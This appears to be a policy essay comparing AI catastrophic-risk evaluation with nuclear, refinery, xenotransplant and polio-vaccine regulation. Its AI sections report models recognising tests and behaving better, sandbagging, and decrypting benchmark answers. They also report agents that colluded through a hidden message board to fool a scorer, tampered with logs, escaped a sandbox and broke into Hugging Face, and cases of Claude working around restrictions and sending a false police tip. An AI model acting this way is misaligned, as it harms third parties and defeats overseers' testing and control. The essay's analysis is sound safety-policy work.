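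It is fairly easy to recognise a recipe for poison as harmful, but much harder to spot a harmful flaw in a long piece of work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) describes checking runs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. On a quick reading, the grader seemed to be wrong, but a closer look showed that the model's description of its solution did not match its code. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable system could behave harmfully in ways their AI judge would miss, and their estimate would then be too low however many samples they took.

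### Models that recognise tests

A drug has the same chemical effect in a trial as in ordinary use, but an AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and the newest models can often detect this.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell which of 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each family of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest one scored highest. These scores measure how well models recognize tests when asked directly, not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they then act differently.

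凤凰网 reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra voiced a suspicion that it was in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for its predecessor. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. In June 2026, Anthropic described test awareness in its Mythos 5 model as "significant, and not always verbalized".

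It is less clear how much this changes behaviour. peralice took a test in which the model had an obvious chance to cheat and added one sentence saying that the test was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This work took a couple of days and covered one test environment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

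Anthropic reported similar evidence for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, signs inside the model suggested that awareness of a test had affected a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) quotes these figures from the company's report in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and points out that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the choices changed, or whether they changed for the better.

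Experiments have given mixed results on whether statements about being tested in a model's written reasoning affect its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted or deleted such statements in the reasoning of open models and saw at most small changes in the answers. It also cites Schoen and colleagues, who made similar edits and found that the rate of covert actions changed. The results may differ because the models differ, as Fable 5.1 and 5.2 seem to.

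For someone trying to bound a rare risk, even occasional recognition is expensive. Take the worst case, a model that behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. Only the tests it fails to recognise then count as evidence:

- 30,000 clean tests, none recognised: risk below 1 in 10,000
- 30,000 clean tests, 95% recognised: 1,500 useful tests, risk below 1 in 500
- 30,000 clean tests, all recognised: no bound

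The 95% figure is plausible. 凤凰网 reports that in tests with an obvious safety conflict, a DeepSeek model showed awareness of being tested 77% to 95% of the time. When the testers presented the task as ordinary engineering or research, the rate fell to between 25% and 67%. More realistic tests therefore help, but it is difficult to make a test look ordinary when it checks whether a model would take part in a catastrophe.

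Developers can also test a model by changing its internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An outside evaluator without access to the model's internals can't do this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one such evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results weren't reliable.

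### A harmful reply is not a catastrophe

Even a perfect forecast of harmful replies would not give the probability of a catastrophe, because most harmful replies don't lead to one. For example, one of Angell and colleagues' 313 requests is about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. A reply could hurt someone but would not cause a catastrophe. Instructions for a weapon might be wrong or incomplete, and an attacker would still have to carry them out and avoid the police. A regulator would also need probabilities for these steps, which the tests don't provide.

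The rate of harmful replies is not a safe upper limit on the risk of catastrophe, because a catastrophe may not require any reply that a judge would call harmful. An attacker can split a dangerous project into innocent questions. An agent can cause damage through thousands of steps that each look like normal work, and several agents can together cause harm that none of them causes alone.

### Showing that a model lacks the ability

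Developers can also argue that a model is safe by showing that it could not cause the harm even if someone wanted it to. If a model lacks the knowledge to make a virus more deadly, no rewording of the question will extract the answer, and it doesn't matter whether the model detects the test as long as it performs as well as it can. A few dozen trials, rather than billions, may be convincing if skilled people work hard to get the model through a necessary step and it fails every time. An inability argument can thus supply the strong prior reason that Littlewood and Strigini thought necessary.

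The argument was easy to make when models were poor at everything dangerous. It becomes harder as they improve, because testers need tasks that the model fails. In June, METR (2026), an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities from the tasks alone. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because Anthropic had supplied additional evidence.

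In September, before Mythos 5.2 was released, METR assessed whether it could fully automate AI research, which could make AI advance faster than people can check it. METR was "uncertain" but thought the model probably couldn't. The judgement relied partly on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic, and Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the text. This was not improper, since METR disclosed it and signed off on the result, but a drug regulator would be uneasy about an upper limit on toxicity that came partly from an interview with the manufacturer.

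Testers also have to be sure that they have seen the most the model can do. A model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and users can add to its abilities after release. Recognizing a test can also inflate a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

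Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* still begins its case on misaligned models with an inability claim, that they are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It lists several limitations, including that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes, that they might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than it thinks. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". It attributes this change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, and the *Risk Report* also discusses the change.

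Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer has to argue instead that the safeguards will hold and that the model will not choose to do harm. Both are claims about how often something fails, so the developer again needs more trials than anyone can run. Littlewood and Strigini thought that when nobody can show the required reliability, society can decide not to use the system, use it with limited confidence, or openly set a weaker requirement for its early years. They considered this a political decision about acceptable risk, and preferred it to claiming more than the technical evidence could prove.

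## Can monitoring after release give warning in time?

Drug regulators rely on the first few injured patients to show them what the trials missed. If the first harmful event from an AI system kills a million people, regulators who rely on the same plan will learn of the danger only after the catastrophe they wanted to prevent.

Industries with rare, very large accidents therefore count smaller events that could have led to one if the remaining safeguards, or luck, had not stopped them. Safety engineers call these events precursors. For example, pilots report aircraft that pass too close to each other, and refineries record leaks that do not catch fire.

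### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at low power and they closed off the leak in time. In March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the operators had received no clear warning about what had happened in Ohio. They made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

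The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme that summer, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The programme mainly estimates the risk from all American reactors together, so a failure at one plant becomes evidence about the others. The analysis has five steps:

1. NRC staff read the event reports that plant operators must file, along with the findings of inspectors.
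2. They discard the events that clearly don't matter. In 2024 they screened out 141 of 165 event reports and analysed the other 24, as Hunter (2025) reports in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*.
3. They place the failures that really happened on a model of the ways a reactor accident can unfold.
4. They ask what else would have had to fail, and combine the probabilities of those further failures. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the reactor core would have suffered severe damage given what had already gone wrong.
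5. They call the event a precursor if that chance is at least 1 in a million, and a "significant" precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In the late 1990s the NRC (1999) aimed for no more than one significant precursor a year.

Suppose a storm cuts a nuclear plant off from the electricity grid, and the first of its two backup generators fails to start. The second one works, so there is no damage. For the core to melt, the second generator would also have had to fail (say 1 in 20), and the staff would have had to fail to restore power before the batteries ran out (say 1 in 50). The conditional probability of a melt is 1/20 × 1/50, or 1 in 1,000, which would make the event a significant precursor.

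The NRC uses a second measure when equipment was broken but no event required it. Suppose the first generator was out of order for 30 days without a storm, and the chance of losing the grid in that time was 1 in 400. The chance of core damage was then 1/400 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 400,000. Subtracting the much smaller risk the plant would have faced with a working generator leaves an increase of about 1 in 420,000. The NRC still counts this as a precursor, although no accident had begun.

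The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* gives the programme's totals for 1969 to 2005, when staff evaluated 63,005 events and conditions:

| Conditional probability of core damage | Number above this level |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 262 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 237 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 166 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 |

One of the top three was a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. If we give each event the lowest probability in its band, the probabilities add up to about 0.36, and the three worst events account for 0.3 of that. A regulator who missed two hundred minor precursors would therefore lose much less information about the total risk than one who missed Browns Ferry.

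### The same calculation for an AI agent

Imagine that an AI agent escapes from a test environment and reaches the internet, and that staff shut it down a day later. An analyst would ask what else would have had to happen for the escape to kill many people. All the probabilities here are invented, and each assumes that the steps above it have already happened:

| Further step | Probability |
|---|---|
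| The agent goes after a critical system, such as the controls of a power grid | 1 in 100 |
| It gets in | 1 in 10 |
| It starts something that could kill many people | 1 in 20 |
| Nobody stops it in time | 1 in 5 |

Multiplying them gives 1 in 100,000. If 50 such escapes happened in a year, the yearly chance of catastrophe from this route would be about 1 in 2,000. That was the break-even level for banning a technology in the earlier example, where an accident would kill a million people. So a regulator could in principle make a decision about catastrophic risk without having observed a catastrophe.

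The four numbers are hard to estimate. Nuclear engineers know how often backup generators fail because they have started them many thousands of times, but nobody has comparable figures for AI agents and power grids. If each of the four guesses could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of 81, which would put the yearly chance anywhere between 1 in 25 and 1 in 160,000. That range is far wider than the two orders of magnitude that Mengesha and colleagues would allow.

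The steps may also be linked. An agent skilled enough to break into a power grid is probably harder to stop than most, so an analyst who based the 1 in 5 figure on experience with weaker agents would underestimate the risk.

AI developers can rerun part of an accident, which gives them one advantage over nuclear engineers. After Claude attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic edited the transcript of one incident to give stronger hints that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 attacked anyway, while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely. With a thousand such replays, a developer could estimate one of the missing probabilities instead of guessing it. However, the model might recognise the replay as a test, and no replay can show how quickly a real power company's staff would react.

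### Texas City: good figures for the wrong danger

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded. The disaster killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board in *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*.

At the CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had concentrated on personal safety, which covers accidents such as slips and falls. BP had wrongly treated declining injury rates as a sign that process safety, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions, was also acceptable.

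A refinery can prevent most falls with handrails and better boots, but these don't stop anyone from overfilling a tower. Falls are also far more common than explosions, so they make up most of any total that includes both. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Safety Culture Weakness Cited in BP Accident* (2007) notes that BP did track some measures relevant to process safety but did not understand or accept them.

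A small incident is a useful warning of a large one only if the two share a cause. An AI company could repeat BP's mistake by treating its figures on distressed users as a measure of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's 65% cut in unsatisfactory replies to these users is good for people in a crisis, but it is very weak evidence about whether an agent will break out of a test.

### The Hugging Face break-in

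The most serious AI precursor on public record happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code, as Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems.

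OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

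Sabin and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, give the dates from OpenAI's own report:

- Late May: an OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alert about suspicious activity. The staff on call trace it to agents using a message board and decide that the test can continue.
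- 8 July: the main part of the attack begins. It peaks between 11 and 13 July.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces that somebody has broken into its systems.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the break-in has affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: another internal alert goes off at OpenAI.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible. It says so publicly the next day.

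OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's security team with detecting and stopping the activity on its servers. In precursor terms, the test environment and OpenAI's monitoring both failed, and the safeguard that held belonged to the victim. Many hospitals do not have a security team as good as Hugging Face's, and Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

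OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around broken or missing tools in unintended ways. This makes the break-in a more informative precursor, because agents with similar training may well do similar things elsewhere.

### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than its earlier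 cybersecurity incidents.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the incident, according to a TechCrunch report that Mitchell (2026) cites in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, so most of the delay came before the company knew about it.

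The false tip could hardly have killed anyone, so its conditional probability of catastrophe is practically zero. But Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its October report as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task. OpenAI's agents did much the same on a far larger scale. Because these small incidents seem to share a cause with a more dangerous incident, they may be better warnings than BP's slips and falls were.

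Anthropic had already missed a more serious case. In July it searched its records and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. The search missed at least one more, from January, which came to light later (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*).

### Whether a warning comes first

There were arguably many warnings before the main attack. OpenAI staff saw the first signs about six weeks before it, and the June alert came 11 days before. Two employees had told executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its models properly during tests, according to a *New York Times* investigation that Marcus (2026) quotes in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that expert assessments and tests of hacking ability had already given reason to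 expect that models could carry out such an attack.

A pessimist would reply that none of this prevented the attack. The staff on call let the test continue. According to the same investigation, executives answered that testing had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time. A delay of 81 days is much shorter than the years drug regulators often take, but each case they miss harms only one patient. With the same delay, an AI company that had a similar incident every week would have about a dozen before anyone learned of the first.

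Both could be right, because the chance of a useful warning depends on how many safeguards are left. Let q be the chance that an event of a certain kind turns into a catastrophe, and d the share of near misses that the company notices. If the events are independent and q and d stay the same, the chance that the company notices at least one near miss before the first catastrophe is d(1 − q) ÷ [d(1 − q) + q]:

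| Chance that one event becomes a catastrophe (q) | Company notices half of near misses | Company notices a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 82% | 47% |
| 1 in 2 | 33% | 9% |

Even very poor monitoring will almost certainly produce a warning in the top row, but in the bottom row the catastrophe will usually come first. More capable models probably move a company down the table because they are better at getting past the remaining safeguards. A long run of harmless incidents with weaker models would not reveal this change.

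The table's figures also depend on near misses being equally visible however dangerous the model is. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs of their actions, but mainly to fool the scorer, and METR and Redwood found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to hide what it had done in the cybersecurity incidents. A model that did try to hide its actions from its operators might leave fewer near misses to find as it became more dangerous.

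Misuse is even harder to monitor. A company can treat blocked requests for help with a weapon as warning signs, but only while the attacker is using the company's own servers. Someone using a stolen model would fail and try again in private, so no one would report the failed attempts.

Precursor monitoring is therefore most useful against the kind of accident that happened in 2026, in which agents pursue a task too far without much effort to deceive people. The warnings in 2026 came early enough, and the main failure was that nobody acted on them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a detector built since then that blocks an attempted escape before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This addresses the delay in acting on warnings, but only for attempts the detector recognises.

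Companies would also have to report what happens in their own tests and internal use of models. The Hugging Face break-in and the cases in Anthropic's October report all occurred during such tests or use, so a regulator who collected reports only about customers' use of released models would have missed them.

### What a near-miss report would need to contain

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal by METR that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones for their causes. METR had itself documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies. For an analyst to calculate a probability from reports like these, each would need several things that news stories and public databases often leave out:

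- **How many similar runs took place.** Three incidents in 140,000 tests and three in 300 would mean very different things.
- **How many incidents the search probably missed.** A company can estimate this by planting staged incidents in its records and checking how many its monitors find.
- **Which safeguards failed, which held, and which the agent never reached.** METR and Redwood could not supply this for the Hugging Face break-in, because their agreement with OpenAI left the effectiveness of safeguards out of scope.
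- **What finally stopped the event.** A safeguard that works nine times in ten will probably work again, whereas luck may not.
- **What else would have had to go wrong,** with a range for each probability and the evidence behind it, including any replays.
- **When the event began, and when somebody noticed it, stopped it and reported it.** These times show whether people could have intervened in a faster event.
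- **The model, its instructions, its tools and its safeguards during the event.** Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the specific prompt it gave the agents.
- **The cause, with a check by outsiders.** In July, OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood later found that the agents could already produce the answers and mostly wanted to learn about the scorer.

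Current public records contain much less detail. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor that covers Anthropic's cybersecurity cases in an entry titled *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The entry's AI-generated summary reports the number of victims, the months involved, the misconfigured test environments and the company's response. That is enough to count the event but not to work out how close it came to something worse.

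Companies have a fair reason to withhold some details. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A regulator could receive the full report in confidence and publish only the score and the general lesson. The regulator would also need outside help with the score. An AI company can estimate how often its agents escape, but only the engineers who run a power grid can judge what an escaped agent could do to it.

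## What have medical regulators done when a treatment could start an epidemic?

A few medical treatments could harm people who never took them, whereas a penicillin allergy endangers only the patient. A transplanted pig organ might carry a virus that spreads from the patient to others. The most widely used polio vaccine contains weakened live virus that occasionally regains its strength and causes outbreaks.

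### Why a pig kidney might endanger other people

Xenotransplantation means transplanting living animal cells, tissues or organs into people. Surgeons are interested in it because human organs are scarce. According to eGenesis, a company that develops pig organs for transplant, more than 800,000 Americans have end-stage kidney disease, but surgeons performed only 28,000 kidney transplants in the United States in 2024. About 60% of patients on dialysis die within five years.

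A transplanted animal organ gives viruses an unusually easy way into a person because it bypasses the skin and gut, and the patient takes drugs that weaken the immune system. Pigs also carry some retroviruses in their own DNA, so keeping the animals clean does not get rid of them. The US Public Health Service's *PHS Guideline on Infectious Disease Issues in Xenotransplantation* (2001) describes experiments in which these viruses infected human cells in the laboratory. Human serum can destroy the viruses, but they resist it after a single passage through human cells. Genetic changes that protect a pig organ from the patient's immune system might also protect the viruses.

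HIV was the precedent that worried officials most. People with HIV can pass it on for years before they fall ill, so the virus had spread widely before doctors knew it existed.

### A moratorium or strict conditions

In *Uncertainty in xenotransplantation* (1998), Bach, Fishman and colleagues called for a moratorium on all human xenotransplantation. Seachrist reported their reasoning for the news service BioWorld. A pig organ may help one patient while putting the population at risk, whereas a vaccine protects the population but harms the occasional person who reacts badly. Patients can accept a risk to themselves, but they can't consent for everyone they might infect. Bach and colleagues therefore wanted a public process to decide whether xenotransplantation should go ahead.

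Daniel Salomon, a transplant researcher whom Seachrist quotes, agreed with everything in the paper except its conclusion. Two months later the same journal published letters by Sachs, Colvin and colleagues (1998) titled *Xenotransplantation-caution, but no moratorium*.

The American government chose something close to that. In October 1997 the FDA had already halted all trials of pig tissue until companies could test both the tissue and the patients for pig retroviruses. In 1999 it told companies not to apply for trials of organs from apes and monkeys until they had enough information about the risks. The 2001 guideline then recommended precautions at every stage:

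- **Animals.** Companies should use closed herds, screen them for infections and normally quarantine each animal for three weeks before taking its organs.
- **Patients.** Doctors should monitor recipients for life, even if surgeons later remove the organ. Recipients and their intimate contacts should not donate blood.
- **Samples.** Companies should store blood from the patient before and after the operation, and every few years for life. They should keep samples and records for 50 years, so that investigators can trace a disease that appears decades later.

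The guideline isn't binding, but the FDA can stop a trial that it considers too dangerous.

Experts at a government workshop in 1997 agreed that nobody could yet say how likely an infection was. They still thought small trials were appropriate, partly because the trials would show how large the risk was. Drug regulators usually learn about side effects from trials too, but in these trials the public shares the risk.

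By 1999, researchers had examined 160 people exposed to living pig tissue up to 12 years earlier and found no sign that pig viruses had infected them. This was reassuring but limited evidence, because by the rule of three, finding no infections in 160 people only puts the risk below about 1 in 53 per patient.

### The pig-kidney trials of 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, NYU Langone Health announced the first operation in EXPAND, a trial of kidneys from pigs with ten genetic changes. The first group will have six patients, with a 12-week wait between the first and second transplants. An independent committee will review the results before the trial continues. Doctors will monitor the patients for life for animal infections. The trial's registry entry, as reproduced by Syfrah (2025), lists October 2075 as the completion date.

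Anyone who touches the kidney, including hospital staff, must also join a monitoring programme for pig infections, according to Northwestern University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Review Meeting Minutes* (2025). The committee noticed that the company's brochure for investigators listed tests for 18 pig pathogens, while the company claimed more than 40 on its website.

eGenesis goes further at the source by using gene editing to inactivate the pig retroviruses. Five patients have received its kidneys since March 2024, and the FDA has cleared a trial of 33 patients that the company expects to start in early 2027. One of the five lived without dialysis for 271 days, and his doctors detected no transmission of pig pathogens, according to Mass General Brigham's *How a pig-kidney xenotransplant served as a successful bridge to human transplant*. The ten changes in the EXPAND pigs serve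 to prevent rejection and limit the organ's growth, so the FDA evidently doesn't require companies to inactivate the retroviruses.

Some monitoring may have become weaker since 2001. A second trial by United Therapeutics, the company behind EXPAND, will follow patients for life unless surgeons remove the kidney, in which case follow-up will end 52 weeks later, according to DecenTrialz. A year of tests would probably catch a virus that doctors know how to look for, but could miss an unknown one that can go as long as HIV without causing symptoms.

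### Why there is no numerical limit

These precautions supplement the usual weighing of benefits and harms. An early version of the FDA's *Guidance for Industry* has headings for risk-benefit assessment, infection screening, patient follow-up and stored samples. But the 2001 guideline sets no maximum acceptable chance of an epidemic.

It would be easy to calculate such a limit and almost impossible to check whether a company met it. Imagine that American hospitals transplanted 28,000 pig kidneys a year and saved 5,000 lives a year by doing so, and that an epidemic would kill a million people. The transplants would save more lives than they cost, on average, if the risk stayed below these levels:

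- chance of an epidemic per year: 5,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in 200
- chance per transplant: 1/200 ÷ 28,000 = 1 in 5.6 million

If none of the 33 patients in the eGenesis trial catches a pig virus, regulators can conclude from the rule of three only that the risk of infection is below about 1 in 11. An infection would also have to spread to cause an epidemic, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely that is. But inspectors can check whether a herd is closed and whether the samples are stored frozen.

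The disadvantage is that without a limit on acceptable risk, nobody can say when the precautions are sufficient. For example, it is hard to judge whether ending monitoring 52 weeks after removal is reasonable or a serious mistake.

### A vaccine that can cause polio

The oral polio vaccine contains weakened live virus, which multiplies in a child's gut and produces immunity there. It is the main reason polio cases have fallen by more than 99.9% since 1988. But the virus sometimes regains its strength within a vaccinated child and causes paralysis, much like an ordinary drug side effect. It can also spread from child to child for a long time in a poorly vaccinated community and become as dangerous as wild polio.

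The vaccine originally covered all three types of poliovirus. Nobody had detected wild type 2 virus since 1999, so the type 2 component now mainly protected children against viruses descended from the vaccine. That component also caused over 90% of the cases in vaccine-derived outbreaks, according to *OPV Cessation*, a page from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, which includes the World Health Organization. An ordinary benefit-risk assessment would have strongly favored removing it.

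A single country could not safely do this alone, because vaccine virus from its neighbours could spread among its newly unprotected children. In 2015, the World Health Assembly, through which governments oversee the World Health Organization, judged that conditions were right for a global withdrawal. Over two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories switched to a vaccine that covered only types 1 and 3.

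Officials prepared several safeguards. Countries were to destroy their leftover vaccine, and laboratories and manufacturers had to contain type 2 virus. GPEI kept a stockpile of type 2 vaccine to fight outbreaks. Countries were also to give children at least one dose of an injected vaccine made from killed virus, which cannot cause polio but is less effective at stopping the spread of polio. GPEI went ahead with the withdrawal even though it had secured only about half of the injected vaccine it needed.

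### The outbreaks after April 2016

Sutter, in *Study shows “the switch” was a success, but challenges remain*, gave an early, favourable verdict on the switch for the World Health Organization. Sutter later helped write the official evaluation, *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024), which concluded that "the switch was a failure". A draft that GPEI (2024) published that April had called it an "unqualified failure".

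The table shows the number of people paralysed in type 2 vaccine-derived outbreaks, using the evaluation's figures:

| Period | Cases | Countries with cases |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 to April 2016 | 318 | 15 |
| Third year after the withdrawal | 84 | 7 |
| Fourth year | 544 | 21 |
| Fifth year | More than 1,000 | 24 |
| Sixth year | 758 | 20 |
| Seventh year | 601 | 20 |
| Whole period to May 2024 | More than 3,300 | 43 |

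The yearly average rose from about 50 cases to more than 400. GPEI spent over $1.8 billion on responding to the outbreaks.

The withdrawal also prevented some harm, because routine doses no longer contained the type 2 virus that had paralysed some vaccinated children. The old vaccine directly caused 200 to 400 cases of paralysis a year, and GPEI attributes up to 38% of them to type 2, so the withdrawal prevented at most about 150 cases a year, or 1,200 over eight years. If outbreaks had continued at their old rate, there would have been about 400 outbreak cases in that time instead of 3,300. On this rough estimate, the withdrawal and the poor response to the outbreaks left at least 1,700 more people paralysed, even after subtracting the cases prevented.

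Planners expected three outbreaks in the first year and fewer each year after that. The number of outbreaks that began with vaccine given before the withdrawal was close to their forecast, but they had not allowed for GPEI failing to stop those outbreaks.

Health workers had to fight type 2 outbreaks with live type 2 vaccine. A campaign that reached nearly every child ended the outbreak, but if it missed many, the vaccine virus could spread among them and start another. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 22 of the 26 outbreak strains detected after the withdrawal came from type 2 vaccine used within the country. A more genetically stable vaccine, introduced in 2021, has reduced this problem, but by May 2024 it had produced at least 15 new strains, which paralysed 94 people.

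GPEI also ran short of vaccine. It had planned a stockpile of 750 million doses but settled for 519 million, and manufacturers had stopped making more because of the containment rules. Between the third and fourth years, cases rose more than sixfold, but doses used stayed at about 110 million. The containment rules also made it hard to bring the old vaccine back, so officials had given up what Sunstein would call an option. GPEI contained the virus too early, when it would have been sensible to wait until the virus was gone.

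Molodecky and Sutter blame GPEI's leaders for not recognising how serious the problem had become. The leaders had more than enough cases to see the danger, but they had not defined in advance what would count as failure and require them to act. They also held no formal review in the third year, when a change of strategy might have prevented much of what followed.

Molodecky and Sutter recommend that GPEI end all persistent vaccine-derived outbreaks before withdrawing the remaining oral vaccine. An outbreak is persistent if the virus is still spreading more than six months after officials classify it as circulating. They also want GPEI to show that it can stop an outbreak within six months of classifying it as persistent. For the withdrawal itself, they recommend reviews every three months and a final judgement after two years, against criteria set beforehand. They suggest starting with low-risk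 regions and continuing to manufacture the vaccine in case countries need it again. These conditions are much stricter than those in 2016, but they still don't include a maximum acceptable probability of an epidemic.

### How far the two cases resemble an AI catastrophe

Xenotransplantation resembles advanced AI in that the patient and the company expect to benefit while strangers share the danger, and nobody knows how likely the worst outcome is. Inactivating a pig's retroviruses is also like showing that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability, because a virus that cannot multiply is harmless however many people it reaches. Neither rules out dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

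But pig kidneys are easier to track than AI models, because doctors know exactly who has received one and a kidney can't be copied as a model can. A 12-week wait after the first patient is useful because an infection would probably take time to spread. An AI model may have millions of users within days of its release, and a test that goes wrong could do damage within hours. Some AI models also behave better when they recognise a test, which viruses don't do.

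The polio vaccine is a better comparison for an AI model whose weights have been stolen or published. The developer can stop offering the model, but copies remain in use elsewhere, just as vaccine virus kept spreading after countries stopped using the vaccine. Withdrawing the model could also weaken defences if security teams had been using it to find and fix the flaws that attackers were exploiting.

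The resemblance is weaker in the size and speed of the harm. The outbreaks paralysed a few thousand people over eight years, which is terrible but far from the mass death of a catastrophic AI failure. Type 2 virus paralyses only about one in 2,000 people it infects, so each case was a late warning of a much larger outbreak, but there was still time to vaccinate other children. GPEI can also learn from its failure before it withdraws the next vaccine.

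## How do regulators limit accidents that could kill many people at once?

Regulators of chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear reactors have decades of experience setting numerical limits on the chance of the worst accidents, whereas the officials who dealt with pig organs and the polio vaccine never set a maximum acceptable chance of an epidemic. Specialists use the term "major hazard" for a site or activity that can kill many people in a single accident.

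### Britain's three bands of risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Britain, including at most chemical sites. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, sorts risks into three bands. For the risk that one person dies, the boundaries are:

| Band | Chance of death per year | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Make the activity safer or stop it, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
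| Tolerable | Between the other two bands | Reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, and review it regularly |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing further |

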